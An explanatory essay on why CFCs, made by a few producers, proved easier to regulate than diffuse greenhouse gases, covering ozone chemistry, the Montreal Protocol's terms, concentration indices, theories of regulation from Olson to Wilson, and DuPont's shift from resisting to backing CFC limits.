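# Concentrated CFC producers and diffuse greenhouse gas emitters: how the number of sources shapes regulation

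## Background: the two groups of gases and what it means for sources to be concentrated

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, aerosol cans and cleaning fluids. They destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. In 1987 governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol, which within a decade required developed countries to stop making and consuming them, except for a few essential uses. Governments have also had treaties on greenhouse gases, which warm the climate, since 1992, but the world emits more carbon dioxide now than it did then.

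The number of sources explains at least part of the contrast. Some twenty chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, while greenhouse gases come from power stations, farms, vehicles and homes in every country, and twenty companies are easier to regulate than a billion households. But CFCs also had many millions of users, and some fossil fuel producers are very large, so this explanation needs more care than it usually gets.

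### What the gases do

A CFC molecule consists of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down. It lasts long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten to fifteen kilometres above the ground, where strong ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom loose. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a lone oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which frees the chlorine to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so losing it lets more of that light reach the ground, causing more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems and damage to crops (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The chemists Mario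 Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in print of this danger in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. The researchers closest to the policy debate had not anticipated this "ozone hole".

Greenhouse gases trap heat by absorbing some of the infrared radiation that the sun-warmed ground gives off and sending part of it back down. The most important are carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so it keeps adding to the warming until emissions reach net zero. *Climate action whose time is here* (2026), an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, contrasts this with the quick relief available from cutting shorter-lived gases such as methane. The two groups overlap because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, as the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975. The same opinion piece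 cites a calculation in *Nature* that the ozone controls could avert roughly 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century. That figure is relative to a world in which nobody restrained CFCs, so it depends heavily on the assumed growth in their use.

### What the treaties limit

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to cooperate on ozone research and exchange information, but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Commission signed on 16 September 1987, introduced limits. According to McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, the protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The threshold suggests that the drafters thought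 they needed the agreement of the countries that consumed the most.

The Protocol limits what each country produces and consumes, rather than what it emits. *Article 1* of the treaty, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), defines production as the amount a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and minus what goes entirely into making other chemicals, known as feedstock use. Recycled gas does not count as production. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore "consumes" a CFC when the gas enters its market, possibly many years before any of it leaks out of a refrigerator.

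The limits also apply to groups of chemicals. Officials multiply the tonnage of each substance by its ozone depletion potential, which measures how destructive it is relative to CFC-11, and add up the results. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which scores 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which scores 0.8. Its calculated production is 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400. If it imports nothing and exports 300 tonnes of the CFC-11, its calculated consumption is 1,100, and the other 300 counts toward the consumption of the importing country. Even a country with no chemical industry has a consumption limit.

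The treaty does not count gas inside finished products, so the coolant in an exported refrigerator counts as consumption in the country where the factory filled it, not the country where it is used. The treaty also excludes feedstock, which is gas that a factory turns into another chemical. In 1987, UNEP's *Article 1* subtracted only destroyed gas, and the members added the feedstock exclusion later. Some feedstock does reach the air, which weakens the case for excluding it. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer found some CFCs, still in use as feedstock, escaping in larger amounts than expected.

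The original cuts were modest. Developed countries had to hold CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce them to 80 per cent of that level in 1993 and 50 per cent in 1998. The members later tightened the schedule several times. UNEP's *Article 2A*, the current article on CFCs, lowers the limit to 25 per cent in 1994 and zero in 1996, apart from essential uses and some production to supply developing countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, called Article 5 countries after the clause that covers them, had more time. UNEP's *Annex A* lists a freeze for them in 1999 at the average of 1995 to 1997, followed by cuts of 50 per cent by 2005, 85 per cent by 2007 and 100 per cent by 2010. The members also created a Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay these countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. At their 2026 meeting they promised it US$695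 million for 2027 to 2029, as VietnamPlus reported in *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

According to Andersen and colleagues, the treaty had ended about 99 per cent of the production and use it covers by 2017. If current policies last, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 assessment that the World Meteorological Organization cites in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Single years are a poor guide to this recovery. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), from the research institute CIRES, attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the band of winds that circles the pole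 in winter. The hole measured 10.5 million square miles at its widest, and the NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had stayed at their 2000 peak.

The climate treaties deal with emissions, whereas the Montreal Protocol controls the production and consumption of chemicals. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 aimed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations but set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries binding limits on their emissions of a group of gases. Developing countries had no such limits, and the United States signed but never ratified. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, with a shared aim of holding warming well below 2°C.

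### Few sources, but at which level?

Source concentration means how few actors account for most of a pollutant. The term is ambiguous unless one specifies whether those actors are producers, sites, users or countries.

The number of CFC sources depends on whether we count the plants that make the gas, the products that release it, or the countries involved. For example, a chemical company makes CFC-12 at one of a small number of plants and sells it, perhaps through a distributor, to one of many refrigerator manufacturers. The manufacturer seals a small charge of it into the cooling circuit and may well use CFC-11 to blow the insulating foam. A household buys the refrigerator, a repairer tops it up some years later, and eventually someone takes it to a dump, where the remaining gas escapes. CFCs therefore come from few plants but escape from a very large number of refrigerators. Counting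 by country gives a different number again, because a country with one plant has the same single seat at a treaty meeting as a country with a dozen.

Once the level is chosen, there are several ways to measure concentration. A simple count of sources is easy to understand, but it gives a company with 1 per cent of output the same weight as one with 60 per cent. Economists who study competition often add up the shares of the four largest firms instead. They also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each firm's percentage share, so that large shares count far more than small ones. The index runs from almost zero, for many tiny sources, to 10,000 (100²), for a monopoly. Here are three invented gases, each with 24 producers.

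| Invented gas | Shares of output | Count | Largest four | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 producers with about 4.2% each | 24 | 16.7% | 417 |
| B | 4 with 20% each, 20 with 1% each | 24 | 80% | 1,620 |
| C | 1 with 65%, 3 with 5% each, 20 with 1% each | 24 | 80% | 4,320 |

For gas C the sum is 65² + 3 × 5² + 20 × 1² = 4,320. The index differs for all three gases, even though they have the same number of producers and B and C have the same four-firm share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would have the same score: 24 for A, about six for B and a little over two for C. Regulating gas B takes a deal among four equal-sized companies, whereas for gas C one company's decision largely determines the outcome. In both cases the twenty small producers make a fifth of the gas and could expand if the large ones stopped, which none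 of these measures captures.

Apply the index to the kitchen, and a million households with one identical refrigerator each score 0.01.

How large a source appears also depends on the unit of measurement. Halon-1301, a firefighting gas that the same treaty covers, has an ozone depletion potential of 10, so a hundred tonnes of it count for as much as a thousand tonnes of CFC-11. A company can therefore look small by weight while doing a large share of the damage.

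### Where a rule applies

A rule's point of control is the place in the supply chain where it applies. Upstream means closer to where a substance is made or extracted, and downstream means closer to its final use and release.

The negotiators of the CFC treaty limited each country's production, consumption and trade instead of regulating emissions directly. McDonald explains that less than 2 per cent of CFCs and halons escaped during production, while most emissions came from use, testing and disposal. Regulating those emissions would have meant regulating end users, whom governments found extremely difficult to monitor and control. Production can serve as a proxy for emissions, with a delay, because a gas must be made before it can escape, and most of what companies make eventually does escape unless someone destroys it.

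The delay can be long. Gas that sits in equipment, foam or storage is called a bank, and a limit on new production does not affect it. A technical expert cited by VietnamPlus estimated that equipment in Vietnam held about 49,000 tonnes of the later refrigerants in 2024, and that discarded equipment accounted for only 560 tonnes that year.

The United States had already tried regulating products that used CFCs. In 1978 it banned nearly all aerosol uses, a sensible place to start because spray cans had taken more than half of American CFC-11 and CFC-12 and release their gas at once. Among companies that reported to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, combined output of the two gases fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, then rose to 806,476 by 1987. McDonald attributes the rebound mainly to growing use in other countries and other applications, as one would expect when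 only a few countries ban one kind of product. A limit on production covers every use of the gas, including future uses, but only in countries that accept the limit.

The Protocol places duties on governments, which then have to impose them on companies. The 1987 text took some account of how those companies were organised. A country could transfer part of its production allowance to another, so that a multinational firm could close an uneconomical plant and concentrate its remaining output elsewhere.

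In principle, upstream control could extend beyond CFCs. Nearly all the carbon in coal becomes carbon dioxide when the coal is burned, so a limit at the mine would also limit emissions. Banerjee (2025), in *Montreal Protocol*, describes a campaign by small island states and Pakistan for a treaty to phase out the production and consumption of fossil fuels, and notes that the Paris Agreement does not explicitly mention such a phase-out. Upstream limits would not cover methane from cattle and rice fields, because it does not come from a mine or chemical plant.

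### Three tests

Having few sources could help a regulator in different ways, and a case may have some of these advantages but not others. Three tests distinguish them, and the tests apply equally well to a refrigerant and to a frontier AI model (one at or near the highest current level of capability).

The monitoring test concerns who can observe the emissions. The number of sites and companies matters a great deal if inspectors must visit sites or audit company accounts. It matters less if scientists can infer total emissions from measurements of the air, although a total alone does not identify who is responsible.

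The next issue is bargaining, which depends on who must agree. It helps to know the share held by the largest few companies or countries, and what those outside the deal could do to undo it. A small group can reach agreement more easily than a large one, but each member also has more power to refuse.

A government can enforce rules on a chemical plant by fining it or withdrawing its licence, but it will struggle to enforce them on every owner of an old refrigerator. No equivalent authority exists over countries. The Montreal Protocol relied partly on restricting trade with countries that did not join. Andersen and colleagues attribute the treaty's quick start to the threat of these restrictions and the fact that almost all the main producing and using countries had signed.

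A good result on any of these tests could have a cause other than concentration. CFC makers also had substitutes to sell, and a company that can sell something else may give up a product with little resistance, however many competitors it has.

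## What theories of regulation predict when costs or benefits are concentrated

Regulators may find it easier to watch twenty companies than a billion households, but twenty companies can also split the cost of a lobbyist more easily, which could make their pollutant harder to regulate. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly by asking how many people a rule helps or hurts and how much each stands to gain or lose.

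### Paying for a shared gain

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often won't pay to pursue it, even if all of them would end up better off. A tariff protects every producer in an industry, and clean air benefits everyone in a city, whether or not they helped bring it about. Each person therefore has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding.

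A group member with a large enough stake will pay for a whole campaign alone. If the campaign costs C and brings the group a total gain of V, a member who receives the share s of that gain will do so when sV is greater than C. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $200 million, and a $10 million lobbying campaign could defeat it. A company with a quarter of the market would save $50 million, so it gains by paying the full bill even if its competitors contribute nothing. Now suppose the same rule would give the public $20 billion worth of better health, spread evenly over a billion households, or $20 each. A $10 million campaign in favour of the rule would repay its cost two thousand times over, but no household would fund it. The total gain must be more than four times the campaign's cost for the company to act alone, and more than a billion times the cost for a household to do so.

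Wikisum's *The logic of collective action*, an anonymous set of student notes, gives Olson's names for these situations. A group is privileged if some member would gain enough to pay alone, and latent if any one member could stop paying without anyone noticing. In an intermediate group, everyone would notice. Twenty companies with 5 per cent of the market each would probably be an intermediate group. Each stands to save $10 million, the full cost of the campaign, so they would have to agree on how to split the bill. A company with 65 per cent of the market could pay for the campaign without such an agreement.

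Lecture notes from UC San Diego apply the idea to American sugar growers, whose government support programme was worth $2.5 billion to them. Seventeen large cane plantations in Florida grew more than half the sugar, so the programme was worth about $73.5 million to each. They had good reason to defend it even if the other 12,983 growers did nothing. The same $2.5 billion divided among 300 million Americans is about eight dollars each, an amount few people will write to Congress about.

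A company that makes a quarter of the supply of a harmful gas bears roughly a quarter of the cost of restricting it, but its owners and staff benefit no more than other people do. Concentrated production therefore gives a company a strong interest in stopping a rule and almost none in the benefits. A large country has more reason to act, because the benefits to its hundreds of millions of people may cover the cost of acting alone.

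### Why an industry might want a rule

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation, whereas the discussion so far assumes they dislike it, and that governments run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt rival products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

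An environmental rule can work as such a barrier. Suppose a government limits output of a chemical to 80 per cent of its past level and divides the quota among the existing makers. No new firm can enter, and if the price rises by half, the existing makers' revenue rises by a fifth (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2) even though they produce less. Expensive safety requirements can have a similar effect. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has pointed out that large drug companies cope with the cost of proving a medicine safe far better than small ones, and that the American banking rules of 2010 drove out many smaller banks.

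Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on truck weights. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and trucks were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average railway haul was long (trucks competed mostly on short trips) and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

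Stigler had less evidence for the claim most relevant here, that concentrated industries get their way more often. He called it a plausible conjecture that they can spend more on a campaign. As a partial test, he examined when states began licensing eleven occupations, expecting earlier licensing where an occupation was large or clustered in cities. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all nine in the direction he expected. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and they were licensed later in states with a lot of livestock relative to the rural population. The farmers presumably knew that they would pay the higher fees. If so, one compact group can delay a rule that another wants.

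Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged this kind of theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in both the argument and the evidence. One weakness is that Stigler allowed only a single winner. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the theory into a model and showed why the winner rarely takes everything. His politician decides whom to favour so as to get the largest majority, M:

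M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from a policy, f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the politician, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes the politician. Suppose ten voters in a thousand benefit and f is 0.9, while hardly any of the other 990 have noticed the cost, so h is 0.005. The politician gains nine supporters and makes about five opponents, and therefore backs the policy. If a newspaper story then raises h to 0.02, the same policy makes about twenty opponents, and the politician no longer gains by backing it, even though f has not changed.

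Peltzman found that even a perfectly organised industry would get less than it wants. Once its profits are close to their maximum, a small price cut costs the industry very little and wins over some consumers, so a vote-seeking politician will insist on one. The regulated price should therefore fall between the competitive price and the monopoly price. Since an industry with a few large firms may already charge a price in that range, Peltzman expected politicians to gain less from regulating its prices than from regulating those of a monopoly or a market with many firms. This prediction has little bearing on pollution, where a rule can benefit voters in ways other than lower prices.

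He also pointed out that high organising costs could enlarge the winning group, whereas Stigler had expected them to shrink it. A group that spends more on organising has less money left to placate opponents, so the politician may do better by bringing some of those opponents into the winning side. Small groups are still likely, but not certain, to have an advantage.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

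The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the theory of industry "capture" was misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent students to study how agencies actually behaved, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. In the introduction to the resulting 1980 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), Wilson wrote that if airlines try to capture their regulator, professors should be expected to try to capture the agency that funds science.

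Wilson's concluding chapter sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a narrow group or on the population at large. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, gives Wilson's names for the four combinations. The examples below come from Stanford lecture slides, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
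| A narrow group | A narrow group | Interest group politics | Telecommunications rules |
| A narrow group | The public | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a loophole |
| The public | A narrow group | Client politics | River and harbour works |
| The public | The public | Majoritarian politics | Higher welfare payments |

In telecommunications, one group of companies fights another, and both can afford lobbyists. People who use a loophole will defend it, while most of the public has barely heard of it, so closing one usually takes a politician or campaigner who makes it a cause. Wilson calls this person an "entrepreneur". Dredging a harbour benefits local shippers and costs each taxpayer very little, which is the situation Stigler had in mind. Higher welfare payments are a less convincing example because the recipients are a fairly definite group, and one could reasonably list them under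 client politics.

A limit on CFCs looks entrepreneurial at first, because a few chemical companies lose sales and everyone benefits from the ozone layer's protection. A carbon tax is harder to classify because it burdens a small number of fuel companies, which can organise against it, but also raises the bills of nearly every household.

### Objections to the table

Wilson did not claim that the table explained everything. DeLong reports that he compared a single theory of regulation to a single theory of disease, and that he gave considerable weight to ideas, including what an agency's executives had learned in college.

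A more damaging objection came from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked about the common case in which nobody knows who will bear the costs. CFCs were such a case. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that when governments started negotiating, no substitute was readily apparent and any substitute was likely to be expensive. A defender of the table can reply that people take sides according to how they expect a rule to affect them, whether or not they are right. That seems reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a company's opposition is the only evidence that it expected to lose money, its expected losses cannot also explain its opposition. A test would need evidence from before the fight, such as the company's investment plans or internal forecasts.

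The role of entrepreneurs also needs explaining. Taken strictly, Olson's argument makes it hard to see why any country has environmental laws, since polluters are few and the people they harm are many. Wilson's second row allows for such laws but does not explain them. Melnick, a political scientist, describes members of Congress who took up regulatory causes, usually in alliance with public interest groups. This partly explains the laws, because a politician who wants votes has a private reason to serve a scattered public. Only the politician then needs the private incentive that Olson's argument requires.

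Even so, the politician needs voters to notice, which means a higher h in Peltzman's formula. The standard American example is Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, although Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* lists public-interest explanations as only one of three views of the federal regulation of that period. A review in Prospect also doubts that scandals still unite the public, citing a survey after the FTX scandal in which 31 per cent of Democrats but only 14 per cent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation.

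Finally, a policy can move from one row to another. Twenty companies may pass the cost of a rule on to millions of customers through slightly higher refrigerator prices. A company that invents a substitute begins to gain from a ban it used to fear, and DuPont, a major CFC maker, came to support international limits. The Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* observes that each new regulation tends to produce interests that depend on keeping it, so a law that began with a lone campaigner may later have an industry's support.

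Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) offers a partial answer by reading Wilson as classifying changes in policy, according to whether each change spreads or concentrates costs and benefits. On that reading, one can classify each tightening of a treaty separately, by who stood to gain or lose at the time. The table then still works as a description, but it can serve as a forecast only if one can tell in advance what will move a policy to another row.

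### Making regulation pay

Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell argued in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994), from a set of environmental cases including the Montreal Protocol, that regulation works best when it gives the regulated industry a tangible benefit. They call a situation "Stiglerian" if companies benefit from a rule and lobby for it while many other people each bear a little of the cost. Such rules tend to last, because the people best able to overturn them want to keep them. In an "Olsonian" situation, the public benefits and a few companies bear the cost, so the companies mobilise against the rule and it is unstable.

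Their earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), is more open about who loses. A rule that turns an industry into a cartel may protect a shared resource, but it harms would-be competitors, consumers or both. Oye and Maxwell accept this harm in exchange for a rule that lasts. Someone who cares mainly about competition or the poorest customers might not, particularly if a tax could protect the same resource and leave the revenue with the public.

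They recommend compensation in Olsonian situations. In the invented example above, the industry would lose $200 million and the public would gain $20 billion, so a payment of 20 cents per household would cover the whole loss. Households will not pay this voluntarily, for the reasons Olson gave, but a government can collect it as a tax. Having few companies also makes it easier for officials to know whom to pay, but each company can hold out for more and has a reason to exaggerate its losses. No international authority can tax countries, so the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund works only because richer governments agree to keep paying into it.

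Their evidence is a set of cases, so it can show that self-interest can sustain a rule, but not how often an industry would have accepted the same rule without a reward.

### Few enough to bargain with, few enough to resist

Bargaining quickly becomes harder as the number of parties grows, because any two of them might have something to settle. Among n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 companies make 190 pairs and the 198 members of a worldwide treaty make 19,503. Roughly ten times as many parties therefore make roughly a hundred times as many pairs. In practice, diplomats negotiate in blocs and companies work through trade associations, which reduces the number of separate negotiations, but forming a bloc also takes bargaining.

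Companies can also fight a rule more easily when there are few of them. Twenty companies can agree on a common position, split the cost and notice who has not paid, while a million small emitters cannot. Whether having few sources helps or hinders a regulator should depend largely on whether, and how much, the companies expect to lose from the rule.

If ease of monitoring and bargaining matters more than organised resistance, governments should regulate concentrated industries sooner than scattered ones, even when the companies lose heavily. If resistance matters more, a concentrated industry that expects to lose should delay a rule for longer than a scattered one would, and governments should succeed mainly after something has changed the industry's expectations, such as a profitable substitute or an offer of compensation. DuPont eventually backed limits on the CFCs it made, while large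 fossil fuel companies lobbied against climate policy. All of these companies had enough at stake to fund a campaign alone, so size by itself cannot explain why they ended up on opposite sides. The order of events is better evidence, especially whether a company had a substitute to sell before it accepted a rule or looked for one because a rule was coming.

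## The CFC producers, 1974 to 1996

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for more than ten years before supporting them in 1986. How much that decision mattered depends partly on how much of the world's supply DuPont and its competitors made, which is hard to establish.

### Counting the companies

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), a survey by the American industry's trade body, lists 20 companies that reported on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. The list includes at most 18 separate groups that were still making the gases in 1981, because Union Carbide had stopped production in 1977 and DuPont and its Canadian company have separate entries. With their subsidiaries, these groups covered at least fifteen countries. Two Indian companies that did not report bring the total to 20.

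No reports came from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe or China. Published figures showed Soviet output growing by 18 per cent a year from 1968 to 1975, and the compilers assumed that this growth had continued at the same rate. They estimated Eastern European output at 15 per cent of the Soviet level and Chinese output at zero.

| 1981 output, million pounds | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
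| Reporting companies | 632.6 | 774.5 | 1,407.1 |
| India (estimate) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe (estimate) | 50.6 | 213.5 | 264.1 |
| Reporting companies' share | 92.5% | 78.2% | 84.1% |

By the same method, the reporting companies made 95 per cent of the two gases in 1974. Part of the fall to 84 per cent in 1981 is real, because the companies' own output dropped by a fifth. The rest comes from compounding Soviet growth at 18 per cent a year, which multiplies the Soviet figure by 2.7 over six years. If Soviet growth had halved after 1975, the companies' share in 1981 would have been about 89 per cent, and if it had stopped, about 93 per cent. Any Chinese output would lower these shares. The survey therefore supports "at least four-fifths" better than an exact figure.

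The missing output adds few owners to the count, because the Soviet state ran its own plants, but it does add a producer that no Western regulator could reach. The Soviet Union received a concession for joining the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that the country could finish the CFC plants it was already building.

A British minister told Parliament that, by British industry estimates, the European Community had made 440,000 tonnes of the four main CFCs in 1986 (43 per cent), the United States 300,000 (29 per cent) and the rest of the world 290,000 (28 per cent) (Hansard, 1987). He had no separate figure for Britain or any other member state, probably for commercial reasons. Britain had two producers, ICI and ISC, and either could have subtracted its own output from a national total to learn the other's. The figures that governments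 sent to UNEP under the treaty were also confidential, as McDonald found when she looked for them. An industry with few companies is easy to monitor, but the public may see less of the resulting data.

The United States is the exception, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to divide a national quota among named companies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Apportionment of baseline consumption allowances for class I controlled substances* lists each company's allowance for each gas, based on its 1986 production and imports. Adding up the allowances for the five CFCs in the original treaty by weight gives these shares.

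| Company | Allowance, million kg | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 149.2 | 46.3% | 2,140 |
| Allied-Signal | 77.6 | 24.1% | 579 |
| Elf Atochem | 55.0 | 17.1% | 291 |
| LaRoche | 28.1 | 8.7% | 76 |
| ICI Americas | 7.7 | 2.4% | 6 |
| Six others together | 4.9 | 1.5% | 1 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 3,090, equivalent to a market of slightly more than three equal companies. Among the three gases with the largest allowances, it ranges from about 2,580 for CFC-11 to about 5,540 for CFC-113, a cleaning solvent for electronics of which DuPont had 70 per cent. The list uses the names of later owners. In 1988 Pennwalt and Racon were still separate from Atochem, the French company that later absorbed them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) put the index at 2,958, with each gas weighted by the damage it does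 to ozone.

The world CFC market was less concentrated than the American one. DuPont had nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s, which would add about 600 points to a world concentration index, compared with more than 2,000 points for its share of the American market.

### How the industry kept count

Each company sent a completed questionnaire to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, which published only the totals. Competitors could therefore contribute without revealing their figures to each other. The questionnaires also covered sales by use, which allowed estimates of how much gas escaped each year.

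The accountants wrote that they had not tried to verify the replies independently. The survey gives an error margin of just over 1 per cent for each gas. The compilers calculated this margin from the companies' own estimates of their probable error, so it accounts for honest measurement errors but not for deliberate misreporting.

Scientists could roughly check reported CFC output against the amount in the atmosphere. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, who had invented an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs, worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, so a large gap between the two figures would eventually have shown up. This check depended on how long the gases last and would have worked as well with a thousand producers. But because there were so few companies, a voluntary survey could cover most of the world with 20 questionnaires.

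The survey also recorded a shift in sales away from aerosols that later mattered to DuPont. Between 1976 and 1981, the reporting companies' sales of the two gases for aerosols fell from 953 million pounds to 489 million, which masked growth in nearly every other use. Over the same period, sales of CFC-11 for closed-cell foam, the kind used in insulation, rose by 88 per cent, and sales of CFC-12 for refrigeration rose by 31 per cent.

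### DuPont resists, 1974 to 1985

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), written with help from company officials, is the most detailed history of DuPont's decisions. After Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their warning in 1974, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for that research. DuPont and other chemical companies gave about $3 million to $5 million toward it. Meanwhile, a spokesman warned that industries directly tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

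DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, was a lawyer who thought the industry harmed itself by fighting every environmental law. DuPont helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, and later broke with its own trade association to support a law making companies pay to clean up toxic waste sites. It was less accommodating about CFCs. According to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace attack on the company, a trade magazine quoted the chairman in July 1975 calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish", two weeks after DuPont had advertised its promise in the New York Times. Greenpeace had reason to choose a damaging quotation, but the quotation is consistent with DuPont's request for delay.

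DuPont's customers began abandoning CFC aerosols before the government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal ban came in 1978. The CFC industry was concentrated and ran a well-funded campaign, but it could not prevent the brands from switching or the government from acting, which counts against the simplest version of Olson's theory. One explanation is that a company selling furniture polish had its own reputation to protect and could switch propellants cheaply.

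The ban left American producers with more factory capacity than they needed. For over a decade they could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans because their governments had rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban.

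In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the controls to other uses. DuPont then helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought producers together with the companies that used the gases. A refrigerator maker had less at stake in CFCs than DuPont did, but user companies were far more numerous and had plants in many more places. The Alliance won producers the support of these companies, which in turn gained a common position. It still exists under the name Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy.

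The CFC industry had little need to lobby in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, but it now stopped the funding. The candidates were either too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more for a new coolant while the old one was available.

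### DuPont changes its mind

In June 1986, about a year after the news of the ozone hole, DuPont scientists Joe Steed and Mac McFarland ran standard atmospheric models that included the renewed growth in CFC production. They found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario and recommended holding world production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce a similar change of policy, then published its own in September.

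In that statement, DuPont supported an international protocol to limit CFC emissions, arguing that only cooperation among countries would be effective. It also asked the EPA to negotiate any American rules with a committee of producers, users, environmental groups and government agencies, and to keep those rules consistent with the protocol.

The EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. The American government opened the treaty talks by asking for a 95 per cent cut by the end of the century and settled for 50 per cent. DuPont supported the result, though it still said publicly that the science justified a limit on growth, not an immediate reduction. By December 1987 the Alliance was praising the EPA's draft rules for carrying out the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

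Six months after the signing, an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the year and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company's analysis had found the new treaty would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century.

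### Profit, science or the threat of American rules

Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation is mainly financial. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned thin margins since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. It also expected them to be more profitable, because few competitors could match the difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment needed to make them. Nobody would buy the substitutes while ordinary CFCs were on sale, so they would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. Most buyers could afford the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

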